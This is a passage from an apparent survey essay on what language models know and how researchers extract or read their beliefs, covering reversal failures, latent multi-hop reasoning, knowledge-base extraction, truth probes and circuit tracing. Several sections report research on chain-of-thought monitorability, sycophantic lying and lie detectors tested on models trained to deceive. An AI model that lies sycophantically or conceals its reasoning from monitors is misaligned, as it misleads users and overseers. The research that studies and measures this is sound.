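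GPT-4 could say whether the sum of two small numbers in its prompt was even without writing the sum, so the comparison itself wasn't the difficulty. The small models had learned to output "October" after a person's name and a question about the birth date, but this did not make October available for a comparison inside the network. A model that gave a full birth date correctly might also fail when asked for the year alone, because in training the month and day had always come first.

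The models were even worse at identifying a person from facts about them. Given someone's birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer, they almost never produced the name, unless some of these details came before the name in the biographies. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-4 could supply the next one 65.9 per cent of the time and the preceding one 0.8 per cent of the time. It was better at recalling the preceding verse of the Bible, where it could write down the verse's number, subtract one and recall the verse with that number. Bible verses appear online with their numbers both before and after the text, so the numbers work as an index.

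### Two steps in one pass

To answer "What element has the atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?", a model needs to know that Nikola Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. If it has to answer immediately, it must find the first fact and use it to look up the second without writing anything in between.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, used invented facts so that no model could have memorised the answer. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on statements that Russ is married to Hay and, in separate documents, that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models learned both facts and could work out where Russ's spouse was born if they first wrote that Russ is married to Hay. Without this step they did no better than chance, even though the training data included direct answers to the same question about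 450 other couples.

Accuracy rose above chance when the two facts appeared in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt. The training result is ambiguous, because the model may learn a direct link between Russ and Showing from a document that mentions one and then the other, which would make the second lookup unnecessary. Another experiment avoided this problem by combining an invented fact with a real one. For example, Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on the fact that an invented woman's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. The model answered about 20 per cent of such questions correctly without writing anything first. It recalled the real fact only about 65 per cent of the time, so it could hardly have scored much above 65 per cent.

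Transformers are therefore capable of two steps in one pass, but often fail to take them. One explanation is that the model finishes the first step too late, because its layers run once, in order. If the fact about Russ is in layer 20 and the fact about Hay is in layer 10, the model has already passed layer 10 when it retrieves "Hay". Eden Biran and colleagues (2024) found support for this using real-world questions. Models often identified the middle item, but later layers did not use it. Copying a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one could correct a wrong answer.

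The order of the layers can't fully explain the failure. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by luck, yet accuracy on the invented pairs was at chance. Balesni and colleagues also trained the first fact of each pair into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second into higher ones, but this did not help. They suspect that the vector that makes a model output "Hay" is not one that retrieves facts about Hay.

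Recent models do much better on facts from their original training. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tested them on questions like the one about Tesla, chosen so that the combined answer was unlikely to appear anywhere in the training text:

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

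With four steps, every model was at or near chance. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting to turn off its written reasoning, so Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any answer that came with reasoning as wrong. He thinks there is a small chance that some of the model's reasoning went undetected and inflated its score.

Filler, a count from 1 to 300 placed after the question, helped the two best models, raising Gemini's two-step score from 46 to 60 per cent. Filler gives a transformer more positions at which to compute but no extra layers, so a shortage of layers probably wasn't the only obstacle. Recent models have also become good at combining facts that they can look up at the same time. In 2023 the researcher Leo Gao predicted that by 2026 models would still be unable to add the atomic number of uranium to Euler's age at death without writing out the steps. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 gave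 the right answer, 168, in all 128 attempts.

The improvement seems to come largely from the initial training on text. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models reason better without written steps as their perplexity falls, that is, as they get better at predicting text. draganover (2026) collects further evidence of this link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. Some changes of architecture also help. draganover mentions a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which sends its activations through the same layers more than once. The result of a first step that finished too late to be used in one pass could then be used in the next.

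### Rules that no document states

In some experiments, fine-tuning leads a model to a conclusion that no single training document contains. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements giving the distance or direction from known cities to a place called "City 50337", for example that it lies 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the researchers added noise to the distances. Afterwards the model could often identify City 50337 as Paris, name its country and say what people eat there, without writing out any reasoning. In another task, a model trained only on inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, such as input 19 and output 6, could write the function's definition (divide by 3 and round down).

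Training may explain why a model can do this but not reverse a sentence. Predicting thousands of distances is easiest if City 50337 has a vector much like that of Paris, so training pushes the two vectors together, and the network then tends to do for City 50337 whatever it does for Paris. If so, the model resembles the speaker in Evans's example, who learns what one name refers to and so understands ten sentences. Reversing a fact about Uriah Hawthorne would require a new link that nothing in training rewards.

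The ability was unreliable. GPT-3.5 failed to learn some of the functions at all, and GPT-4 did better on every task where Treutlein and colleagues compared the two. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) extends the finding to a model's own behaviour. It reports that models can describe a behaviour they were trained to display, even when the training data only showed examples of it.

### The prompt and the weights

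Language models can generally reverse a fact that is in their prompt, even when they fail to reverse one from their training. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared the two by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information in its prompt and through fine-tuning. The model reversed facts almost perfectly when the whole of Berglund and colleagues' data set was in its prompt, but its accuracy was close to zero after it was fine-tuned on the same data. It also did much better from the prompt than from fine-tuning on syllogisms with nonsense words, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon."

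Attention may explain this. When a sentence is in the prompt, both of its names have activations, so attention can retrieve one name when a question mentions the other. After fine-tuning, only the changes to the weights remain, and they are triggered by the name that came first in the training sentence.

Fine-tuning produced some correct reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge. A model that has read that birds include eagles may also have read that eagles have wings, which gives it another way to conclude that eagles are birds. Lampinen and colleagues describe this route as associative, if not logical. A real encyclopaedia contains many such connections, so experiments on isolated invented facts probably exaggerate how often models fail in ordinary use.

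Treutlein and colleagues had found the opposite, that fine-tuning worked better than prompting. Their tasks required a model to pool evidence from hundreds or thousands of examples, of which the prompt held at most 200, and the model could not write anything before it answered. Lampinen and colleagues mostly asked models to use one or two statements in a new way. Fine-tuning seems better suited to pooling many examples, and prompting to finding new uses for a few statements.

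The two methods can also work together. Lampinen and colleagues put the training documents in a model's prompt, had it write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, and then fine-tuned a model on these along with the originals. Fine-tuning then worked about as well as putting the documents in the prompt, and in many cases better. The originals already implied everything in the added sentences, but adding them made the information quicker to get at, which is what explicitness amounts to on Kirsh's account. The method resembles forward inference in a knowledge base, and as there, stored conclusions remain after the original fact is corrected.

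### Changing one fact

If a model has a theory of where things are, changing one fact should change whatever depends on it. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France. Roi Cohen and colleagues (2023) called such changes ripple effects and tested them with about 5,000 edits. They checked whether each edit carried over to logical consequences, two-step questions and other names for the same subject, and whether it left alone the facts it shouldn't affect. The editing methods of the time often failed to produce consistent changes. Stating the new fact in the prompt gave the best results, as one would expect from the experiments of Lampinen and colleagues.

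A failure of this kind has two possible causes. The model may be unable to infer France from Paris in the middle of a computation, as with Russ and Hay. Or it may have stored the Space Needle's country separately, having read it many times, so that it can give the old answer without working it out from the city. Cohen and colleagues worked with models up to the generation of GPT-3. Better reasoning in newer models would remove only the first cause.

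It is also hard to say which other beliefs should change when a fact is edited. Peter Hase and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that there are usually several ways to revise them. If the Space Needle is in Paris, perhaps someone moved it, or perhaps it was always there and the histories of Seattle are wrong. A rational reasoner would weigh these possibilities by how probable they were beforehand.

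Suppose that 80 per cent of people born in Vienna speak German and 5 per cent of people born in Lisbon do. A reasoner believes that Anna was born in Vienna, then learns that she was born in Lisbon. If her birthplace was its only evidence about her languages, the probability it assigns to her speaking German should fall from 80 to 5 per cent. If it had also read an interview she gave in German, that probability should hardly change. The right revision depends on the grounds for each belief. Some knowledge bases record those grounds, but a language model's weights contain no separate record of which facts the model read and which it could only have inferred.

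Hase and colleagues built a training corpus for which they could calculate what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would believe after each edit. After an edit, the language model generally reproduced the new fact, but its probabilities for related facts did not change as the ideal reasoner's would.

### Instant access and missing links

When a model writes "Tesla died at 86", the number becomes part of its input. For the next word, the model looks up the vector for "86" in its token table and starts again from the first layer, so neither the order of the layers nor the mismatch between output and cue prevents it from using the number. The model has turned a stored fact into a premise in the text, much as a Prolog program replaces its question with the condition of a rule and searches again.

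Models that fail comparisons and two-step questions when they must answer at once usually succeed with the same weights when they can write down the intermediate fact. These failures therefore count only against the claim that models have instant access to the consequences of what they store. A Prolog program would also fail to place Paris in France if it could only look up a single line, because it needs several steps, and nobody counts this against its theory.

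Reversal failures are more serious. Writing out intermediate steps helps a model use facts it can retrieve, but a model that has only read "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne" retrieves nothing relevant when given Hawthorne's name. Asked to name the son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer, Tom Cruise's mother, a model could list famous people and recall each one's mother, but this works only if Cruise is on the list. The reversed fact is an implicit belief in Levesque's sense because it follows from what the model has learned, but the model may have no procedure for reaching it. When training presents a fact in only one direction, the weights seem to hold a link from a cue to an answer rather than the relation between two things that a theory would contain.

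## Can a model's knowledge be written out by questioning it?

A language model's knowledge passes the test of statability only if it fits into a short written statement that predicts the model's answers, including its mistakes. The most direct way to get such a statement is to question the model, which requires no access to its weights.

Asking a model for everything it knows at once doesn't work. In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT how many people it knew, and it replied that it didn't "know" any individuals. Yet GPT-4.1 supplied facts about 1.2 million people when questioned about one thing at a time.

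In 2019, Fabio Petroni and colleagues proposed treating language models as knowledge bases. They turned known facts into sentences with a gap, like "The capital of France is …", and counted how many gaps a model filled correctly. Such a test covers only what the tester thought to ask. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues avoided this limit in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) by taking each new question from the model's earlier answers.

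### Following the names

Their project, GPTKB, works like this:

1. The researchers ask a model for every fact it has about one entity. The first run began with Vannevar Bush, the engineer who wrote about linking documents together in 1945.
2. The model answers in triples of subject, relation and object, such as Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT.
3. The researchers ask the model which of the objects are named entities. MIT is one, but a date isn't.
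4. They ask for every fact about each new entity, and carry on from there.

Afterwards they merge relations that differ only in wording, such as `isA` and `instanceOf`. The first run used GPT-4o-mini and took 27 hours. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) used GPT-5.1 with help from the smaller GPT-5-mini.

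| | GPTKB | GPTKB v1.5 | GPTKB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Cost | $3,500 | $14,000 | $6,992 |
| Triples judged true | 31% | 75% | 94.5% |

Better models explain part of the rise in accuracy. On samples of similar size, web searches confirmed 38 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's triples and 78 per cent of GPT-4o's. But the tests also differed. A Llama model judged triples from the first two versions, using a few search results for each, and rated another 61 per cent of the first version's triples as plausible but unconfirmed. People checked 200 triples from the newest version and found 2 per cent false.

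GPTKB 2.0 also separates things that share a name. The city of Munich and the film *Munich* look identical in a model's answers, so a method that identifies entities by name alone treats them as one. GPTKB 2.0 gives each entity a number and a description, and when a name comes up, it prompts the model to choose which existing entity is meant, if any. Using names alone would have given the eurozone 365 members. With this step it had 30, compared with 21 in reality. The knowledge base therefore contains decisions about identity that the model makes only because it is prompted to.

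### Does the questioning end?

*Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025) tests whether a model ever runs out of answers when the questions are restricted to small subjects. With GPT-4.1-mini, all 30 standard runs in English ended. They covered ancient Babylon, a television comedy and the German stock index. The runs on Babylon each took about three hours and produced about 1,700 entities. In Italian, German and French, the runs on Babylon were still generating near-synonyms after 96 hours, such as "government of Elam" and "government of Elam during the Babylonian period". Llama 4 Scout had produced 2.5 million triples on the same subject by then, most of them invented. Teuken, a smaller European model, got stuck adding syllables to a Babylonian name, which became "Nabu-mukin-zeri-mu-mu-mu" and so on.

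The researchers stopped the first two full-scale runs of GPTKB before the runs were complete. Even if the questions about most subjects eventually run out, a single subject that leads the model to invent answers could keep a run going indefinitely.

Repeating a run gives a list of similar length but different content. When GPT-4.1-mini was questioned about Babylon twice with the same settings, only about a third of the entities named in either run appeared in both under exactly the same name, although 58 per cent had at least a very close match. Well-known entities were more likely to appear in both runs than obscure ones.

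### One-sided marriages

The lists look least like a theory where one fact implies another. In GPTKB v1.5, only 16 per cent of the statements that one person is married to another are matched by the reverse statement. Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 directly about 100 of the missing reverse statements. It named the right person 9 per cent of the time, gave no answer 13 per cent of the time, and gave a wrong answer the rest of the time.

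A programmer could fill all these gaps with one rule, that marriage is mutual. The rule would make the record more accurate about who is married to whom but less accurate about GPT-4.1, because it would predict answers that the model usually fails to give. A faithful record of the model has to keep the gaps, along with errors such as GPT-4.1's answer that William McKinley represents Ohio's 7th congressional district. GPTKB can keep both, but only by remaining a list of a hundred million triples rather than a short statement of what the model knows.

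### Distilling a microtheory

In *From Models to Microtheories*, Weir, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2024) looked for what they call a microtheory, a small set of English sentences from which the answers to questions on some topic follow. They started with 854 multiple-choice school science questions on nine topics, including genetics and forces.

For each question, GPT-4 wrote a list of facts that would help prove the answer. A filter removed sentences about the particular situation in the question, such as "the man is running", which left 20,561 general statements. Many of these were near-duplicates, so the researchers converted each sentence to a vector and dropped one of any pair that was too similar. They then used a second network to find and remove sentences that followed from others. If the list contained "all metals conduct electricity", for instance, they could drop "copper conducts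 electricity". These two steps cut the list to 8,722 facts.

The researchers then ran an entailment engine, a program that searches for a chain of sentences leading to an answer. It works backwards from the conclusion much as the Prolog program does, except that trained language models check whether each step holds. It found proofs for 744 of the 854 questions (87 per cent). More than half of the 8,722 facts appeared in no proof. The smallest set of facts that gave all 744 questions a complete proof contained about 800.

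Weir and colleagues compared three ways of choosing facts for a core of a fixed size. Picking the most frequently used facts tends to keep two versions of the same law, such as "force equals mass times acceleration" and "the force needed for a given acceleration depends on mass". Picking facts to fully prove as many questions as possible can leave other questions with none of the facts they need. The third method, which covered the training questions best, gives partial credit. A question whose proof needs four facts counts as 0.75 if the core contains three of them.

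To test the facts, they added them to Wikipedia as a source for the engine and gave it new questions. With Wikipedia alone, the engine chose the right answer 69.2 per cent of the time. Adding a core of 100 or 500 facts generally made no difference. A core of 1,000 raised accuracy to about 73 per cent, and the full pool of 20,561 raised it to 78 per cent. Much of the useful content was evidently outside the core.

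### What one fact per question means

The microtheory has 800 facts for 744 questions, a ratio of 1.08. In Evans's example of a very small language, 21 axioms were enough for 100 sentences, a ratio of 0.21. By that standard, the microtheory hardly compresses school science.

The ratio understates how much the proofs share facts, because a proof can need several. If the average proof used three, 744 proofs with nothing in common would need 2,232 facts. A few dozen facts each appeared in the proofs for more than ten questions. Proofs for 22 questions used the fact that the Earth turns on its axis once every 24 hours, but only one used the fact that lava beds are igneous rock.

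Even a good theory needs particular facts to apply to anything. Weir and colleagues point out that concluding a dropped pencil will fall takes both the principle of gravity and the fact that a pencil is denser than air. If nearly every question needed one such fact of its own, a few dozen principles could supply the rest of the knowledge and the total would still be about 800. A ratio near one is therefore compatible with GPT-4 having general principles of science, but it doesn't show that it has them.

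The method may also have pushed the ratio up. GPT-4 wrote its facts for one question at a time, so it could word the same principle differently each time, and the engine can then miss a proof that two questions could have shared. The procedure also only selects sentences and never writes a more general one. Given a few records of falling stones, for example, it could not produce the law that covers them unless GPT-4 had also stated that law. The ratio would probably fall with more questions on each topic, since later questions could reuse facts already on the list.

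Comparing subjects is more informative because the method stays the same. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the engine needed 890 facts to prove 562 answers, or 1.58 per question. Weir and colleagues estimated that it would take about 940 training questions in science, and about 8,950 in medicine, before the pool held at least one highly relevant fact for 90 per cent of new questions. School science seems to depend more on reusable principles than medicine does.

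A microtheory also falls short as a statement of GPT-4's knowledge. The engine tried to prove the correct answer to each question, whether or not GPT-4 would have chosen it, so the microtheory can't predict GPT-4's mistakes. It consists of what GPT-4 can write to support an answer, which may differ from whatever leads it to give that answer.

### Repairing contradictions

A model's answers may also contradict each other. Nora Kassner and colleagues developed two systems that look for such conflicts and resolve them. The 2021 system keeps a memory of a model's answers and uses it to make later answers consistent. The 2023 system builds a belief graph, which links statements that the model accepts to the answers they support or rule out.

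Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.95 to "a bat is a mammal", 0.80 to "mammals do not lay eggs" and 0.60 to "a bat lays eggs". The three can't all be true. A program called a constraint solver can look for the revision that makes the claims consistent with the least loss of confidence, and here it would reject "a bat lays eggs". If the model had assigned that claim a higher confidence than "mammals do not lay eggs", the solver would have rejected the rule about mammals instead, so a consistent set of claims may still be wrong.

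A repaired graph is closer to a theory in the deductive sense than the raw answers are, but it describes the model and the solver together. The repair doesn't change the weights, so the model on its own will still answer that bats lay eggs. A better repair therefore makes the graph less useful for predicting the model's answers without the solver.

### What the request leaves out

The wording of an open-ended request affects what a model lists. GPTKB's prompt mentions 50 to 100 or more facts for very popular subjects and 5 or 10 for less popular ones. In the first run, 860,000 entities had 10 triples and 66,000 had 50, so the number of facts listed about an entity partly reflects the prompt.

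A model also leaves out things it could supply if asked. GPT-4.1 mentioned gender for only about 22 per cent of the people in GPTKB v1.5, and more often for women than for men. The knowledge base drawn from GPT-5.1 contains about twice as many men as women. These figures don't show how many men and women either model has information about. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) calls what a model brings up in response to an open request "stated knowledge", and offers a benchmark of 10,000 entities for measuring it.

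Direct questions seem to be less sensitive to phrasing, at least in recent models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, once in words close to the source and once in more natural wording. They found no significant difference between the two wordings in any of 104 comparisons. However, they compared whole distributions of scores, so they could have missed a difference if a model got some facts right only in the first wording and about as many right only in the second.

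### Answers that never come out

A model may never give some correct answers, however often it is asked. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 questions to three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They ranked the answers in several ways. One used the probability that the model would generate each answer. Another used a linear probe, trained on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's activations.

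For example, Gemma 2 9B was asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same number, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. The six candidate answers were two correct ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The model's probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three pairs, and the probe did so in all eight.

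Across the three models, the probe's scores were on average 40 per cent higher, in relative terms, than those of the best method based only on outputs. The gap ranged from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. In 9 per cent of questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts. When the researchers added that answer to the candidates by hand, the probe ranked it above every wrong one.

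The probe only identifies correct answers among candidates it is given, which is easier than finding them. Questioning a model can also reveal some of what it recognises, without access to its internals. In every setting, asking the model whether each candidate was true ranked the candidates better than its probability of generating them did. Someone who already has a list of candidates can therefore learn more by asking about each one than by waiting for the model to name them.

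### Missing or out of reach?

Calderon and colleagues tried to separate facts a model has never stored from facts it has stored but can't retrieve. They gave the model the original Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the answer, and counted a fact as encoded if the model could either complete the passage or answer a question placed at the end of it. They counted the fact as known only if the model also answered four questions without the passage, two in each direction. For instance, it had to answer both where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

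GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Rare facts were harder to retrieve. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5 per cent of facts from the most visited pages and 94.5 per cent from the least visited. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6 per cent of the popular ones and 63.3 per cent of the rare ones.

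Part of the gap between encoding and knowledge comes from the definitions. A model counts as encoding a fact if it succeeds at either of two tasks, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it answers all four questions correctly. The passage, typically about 100 words long, may also contain clues to the answer, and a model may complete it only because it has memorised the text. Allen-Zhu and Li's models that could recite a biography but not answer questions about the person would pass this test of encoding.

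The results on reversed questions are open to a similar doubt. Models did worse on them than on forward questions when they had to produce the answer, but not when they could pick it from several options. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the link exists in both directions and that only recall fails. But multiple choice may simply remove the need for a reversed link. If a question about the Boardwalk club lists "Oasis" as an option, a model can go from Oasis to the club, which is the direction it learned.

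Written reasoning is better evidence that many missing answers are in the weights. In models built to reason, it recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, compared with 5 to 20 per cent of those that were not encoded. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar effect from further training. When a model occasionally gives the right answer, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs) can make it do so reliably without adding new information. The method needs some correct answers to reward, so it would not help with those that Gekhman and colleagues never saw in 1,000 attempts.

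### Stating, acting and having available

An interview records what a model states, which may differ from what it acts on. A model might answer that a museum is closed on Mondays, yet schedule a Monday visit there when asked to plan a week in the city. The small models that could give a person's birth month but had trouble comparing it with someone else's had a milder form of this problem. Systems can also act on something they don't state, as Dennett's chess program did when it moved its queen early. To find out what a model acts on, researchers have to set tasks that depend on a fact without mentioning it. GPTKB and the microtheories don't include such tasks, so neither shows which of the listed facts would guide a model's behaviour.

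How much knowledge can be drawn from a model's weights depends on the method used. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro fail on at least a quarter of the Wikipedia facts when questioned directly. They fail on 11 to 12 per cent when they reason in writing, and on 2 to 5 per cent when given the original passage. A statement of what a model "knows" is therefore ambiguous unless it names the method.

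## Can a model's beliefs be read from its internal activity?

A model's answers are an uncertain guide to what it acts on, so researchers with access to its activations can look there instead for what it treats as true while it is running. If they succeed, a model could pass the test of statability even if it can't describe itself.

### From concepts to thoughts

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that researchers need to find the propositions a model represents, not only its concepts. A proposition combines concepts into something true or false. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and the concepts alone don't show which. Researchers also need to know the model's attitude to the proposition, such as whether it is a belief or a goal. If a system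 represents the proposition that lenders often refuse a certain group, it may be describing an injustice it believes exists, but it would be committing one if the proposition were its goal.

Chalmers distinguishes standing attitudes from current ones. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. In a network, standing beliefs would be in the weights and current judgements in the activations. Most available tools read activations, so they can detect a standing belief only after some input has turned it into a current judgement. As in an interview, a researcher who never mentions Paris won't find out what the model believes about it.

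The long-term goal that Chalmers sets is thought logging, in which a second system monitors a model's computations and writes out its attitudes as they change. For a model planning a week in a city, part of the log might be:

```
Goal: the user visits the museum this week
Judgement (probability 0.9): the museum is closed on Mondays
Judgement (probability 0.8): Tuesday is free
Action: put the museum on Tuesday
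```

Ideally the log would also record which judgements led to which others, and through what mechanisms. It would then be closer to a theory than GPTKB's list of triples is, because it would show what the model derives from what. Chalmers expects the project to take decades.

### How a truth probe works

To find judgements, researchers most often use a truth probe. They collect simple statements whose truth they know, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Japan", and run the model on each. They record the vector *h* at the final full stop in some layer, and subtract μ, the average of all these vectors. A linear probe then calculates

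*p*(true) = σ(*w*·(*h* − μ)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ)

Training looks for a vector *w* that makes *p* high for true statements and low for false ones. This vector is the "truth direction".

Suppose that, after subtracting μ, the true statements average (1, −0.5) and the false ones average (−1, 0.5). One simple choice for *w* is the difference between these averages, (2, −1). A new statement at (1.5, 0.5) then scores 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 2.5, which σ turns into a probability of 0.92.

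*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) compared this choice of *w* with more common ways of fitting a probe, using Llama-2 models. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") could label statements about the meanings of Spanish words as true or false with over 95 per cent accuracy. The probes were detecting more than how likely the text was. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model assigned "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false. Probes trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance on some sets of statements like this.

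Marks and Tegmark also had the model label statements about Spanish words as true or false, and added the truth direction to its activations when the statement was false. A score of 0 means that this had no effect, and 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction calculated from averages over city statements and their negations scored 0.85. Logistic regression, the usual fitting method, gave a probe that was about as accurate, but its direction scored only 0.33.

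However, a direction calculated from likely and unlikely text that contained no facts scored 0.70. Truth and probability were almost perfectly correlated in the Spanish statements, so this experiment could hardly distinguish the two.

### Four standards for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards, each a matter of degree, for deciding whether an internal state is enough like a belief to be called one. The state should be accurate where the model can be expected to have true beliefs. It should be coherent, so that a statement and its negation get opposite verdicts and rewording a statement doesn't change its verdict. It should be uniform, so that one method of reading it works across subjects. Finally, the model should use it to produce its output.

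Truth probes are accurate, at least for simple facts. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that probes separated true and false statements about animals perfectly in Llama-3.1-8B, but performed at or near chance on the same network with random weights. The probes must therefore have been detecting something the model had learned.

Early probes failed badly on coherence. Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes trained on statements without the word "not". When they added negated statements about common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. A probe that has learned only an association between Paris and France will also classify "Paris is not in France" as true.

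Probes do better on newer models. Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated ones, for six topics. The probes beat chance on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-3.1-8B and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, though a probe can beat chance and still make many errors. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that accuracy also depends heavily on the layer. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe that was nearly perfect on plain statements got nearly all the negated ones wrong. By the middle layers, it did well on both. The early layers seem to represent whether the words belong together, and the model takes the "not" into account in later layers.

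Getting negation right is only a small part of coherence. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models' representations against formal theories of probability and found little exact coherence. It proposes measuring how far a model departs from exact coherence instead of treating any departure as a failure. That seems reasonable, since people's beliefs aren't fully coherent either.

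The evidence is mixed on whether a model represents truth the same way across subjects. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B: definitions, empirical facts, logic, events in fiction, and ethics. A probe trained on any one of them worked well on the others. But these probes were barely better than chance at detecting "sycophantic lying", where the model drops its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. A probe trained on everything together did well on all of it, so some common direction exists, even if training on one subject doesn't find it. It's also possible that some of the sycophantic answers weren't lies, since a model that defers to someone with a doctorate in mathematics may have changed its mind.

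Probes are less reliable when a model has to work something out. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions appeared early for statements about where cities are, but much later for arithmetic and for statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. Probes also transferred less well between tasks that needed several steps.

Even for a single question, a linear probe's classification of an answer as true or false can reverse during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B that it was "opposite day" and gave it examples of reversed answers. Their probe then scored false answers as true. They retrained the probe to classify answers correctly despite this prompt, then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot comes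 to claim that it is conscious. The probe's scores hardly changed for basic science questions, but they reversed for questions such as whether the model has subjective experiences. The effect was much weaker when the model read a science-fiction story presented as a story.

The use standard is the hardest to meet. Marks and Tegmark's interventions show that a direction can affect how a model labels statements, which is a narrow task. Ying and colleagues found that steering a smaller Llama model along directions specific to one subject slightly raised its preference for correct answers to factual questions, while steering along the direction common to all subjects slightly lowered it. So the direction that best satisfies uniformity may not be the one the model uses.

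*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. Detectors based on activations or output probabilities had worked on models told to lie, but were much less accurate on these models. A detector that read the models' written reasoning still got 82 per cent right, averaged over lies and honest answers, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used written reasoning to confirm what the models believed. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

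### Features and circuits

A truth probe tests for one property that a researcher has chosen. A sparse autoencoder learns a set of features, called a feature dictionary, for representing a model's activations. This dictionary can also reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. Researchers label each feature by the inputs that activate it.

Chalmers discusses a 2024 dictionary of 34 million features for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it, and when researchers amplified it, the model kept talking about the bridge. But the labels given to features can be misleading. One feature is labeled sycophancy, but people can flatter without thinking about flattery, so the feature may mark a habit of the model rather than a concept it has in mind.

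A list of active features doesn't specify a proposition, because it leaves out how the features are related. "Paris is in France, not Italy" and "Paris is in Italy, not France" could both activate features for Paris, France, Italy and "not". Giving each proposition its own feature would solve this but soon become impractical. A thousand people and a hundred countries need 1,100 features, but giving a feature to every statement that a certain person lives in a certain country would take 100,000.

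Jiahai Feng and colleagues (2024) instead relied on binding, the way a network links items to one another. A network also needs binding to tell "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats". The researchers trained one probe to detect names, another to detect countries, and a third to detect which name the model had linked to which country. By combining the three, they could read statements such as "Greg lives in Italy" from the activations. Chalmers considers this a promising step towards thought logging, but the researchers had to decide in advance which kinds of statement to look for.

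Circuit tracing adds information about how features affect one another. Jack Lindsey and colleagues, who studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, also traced how it completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They replaced the model's feed-forward blocks with a dictionary of features and calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The Dallas features also contributed to "Austin" directly, but more weakly. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

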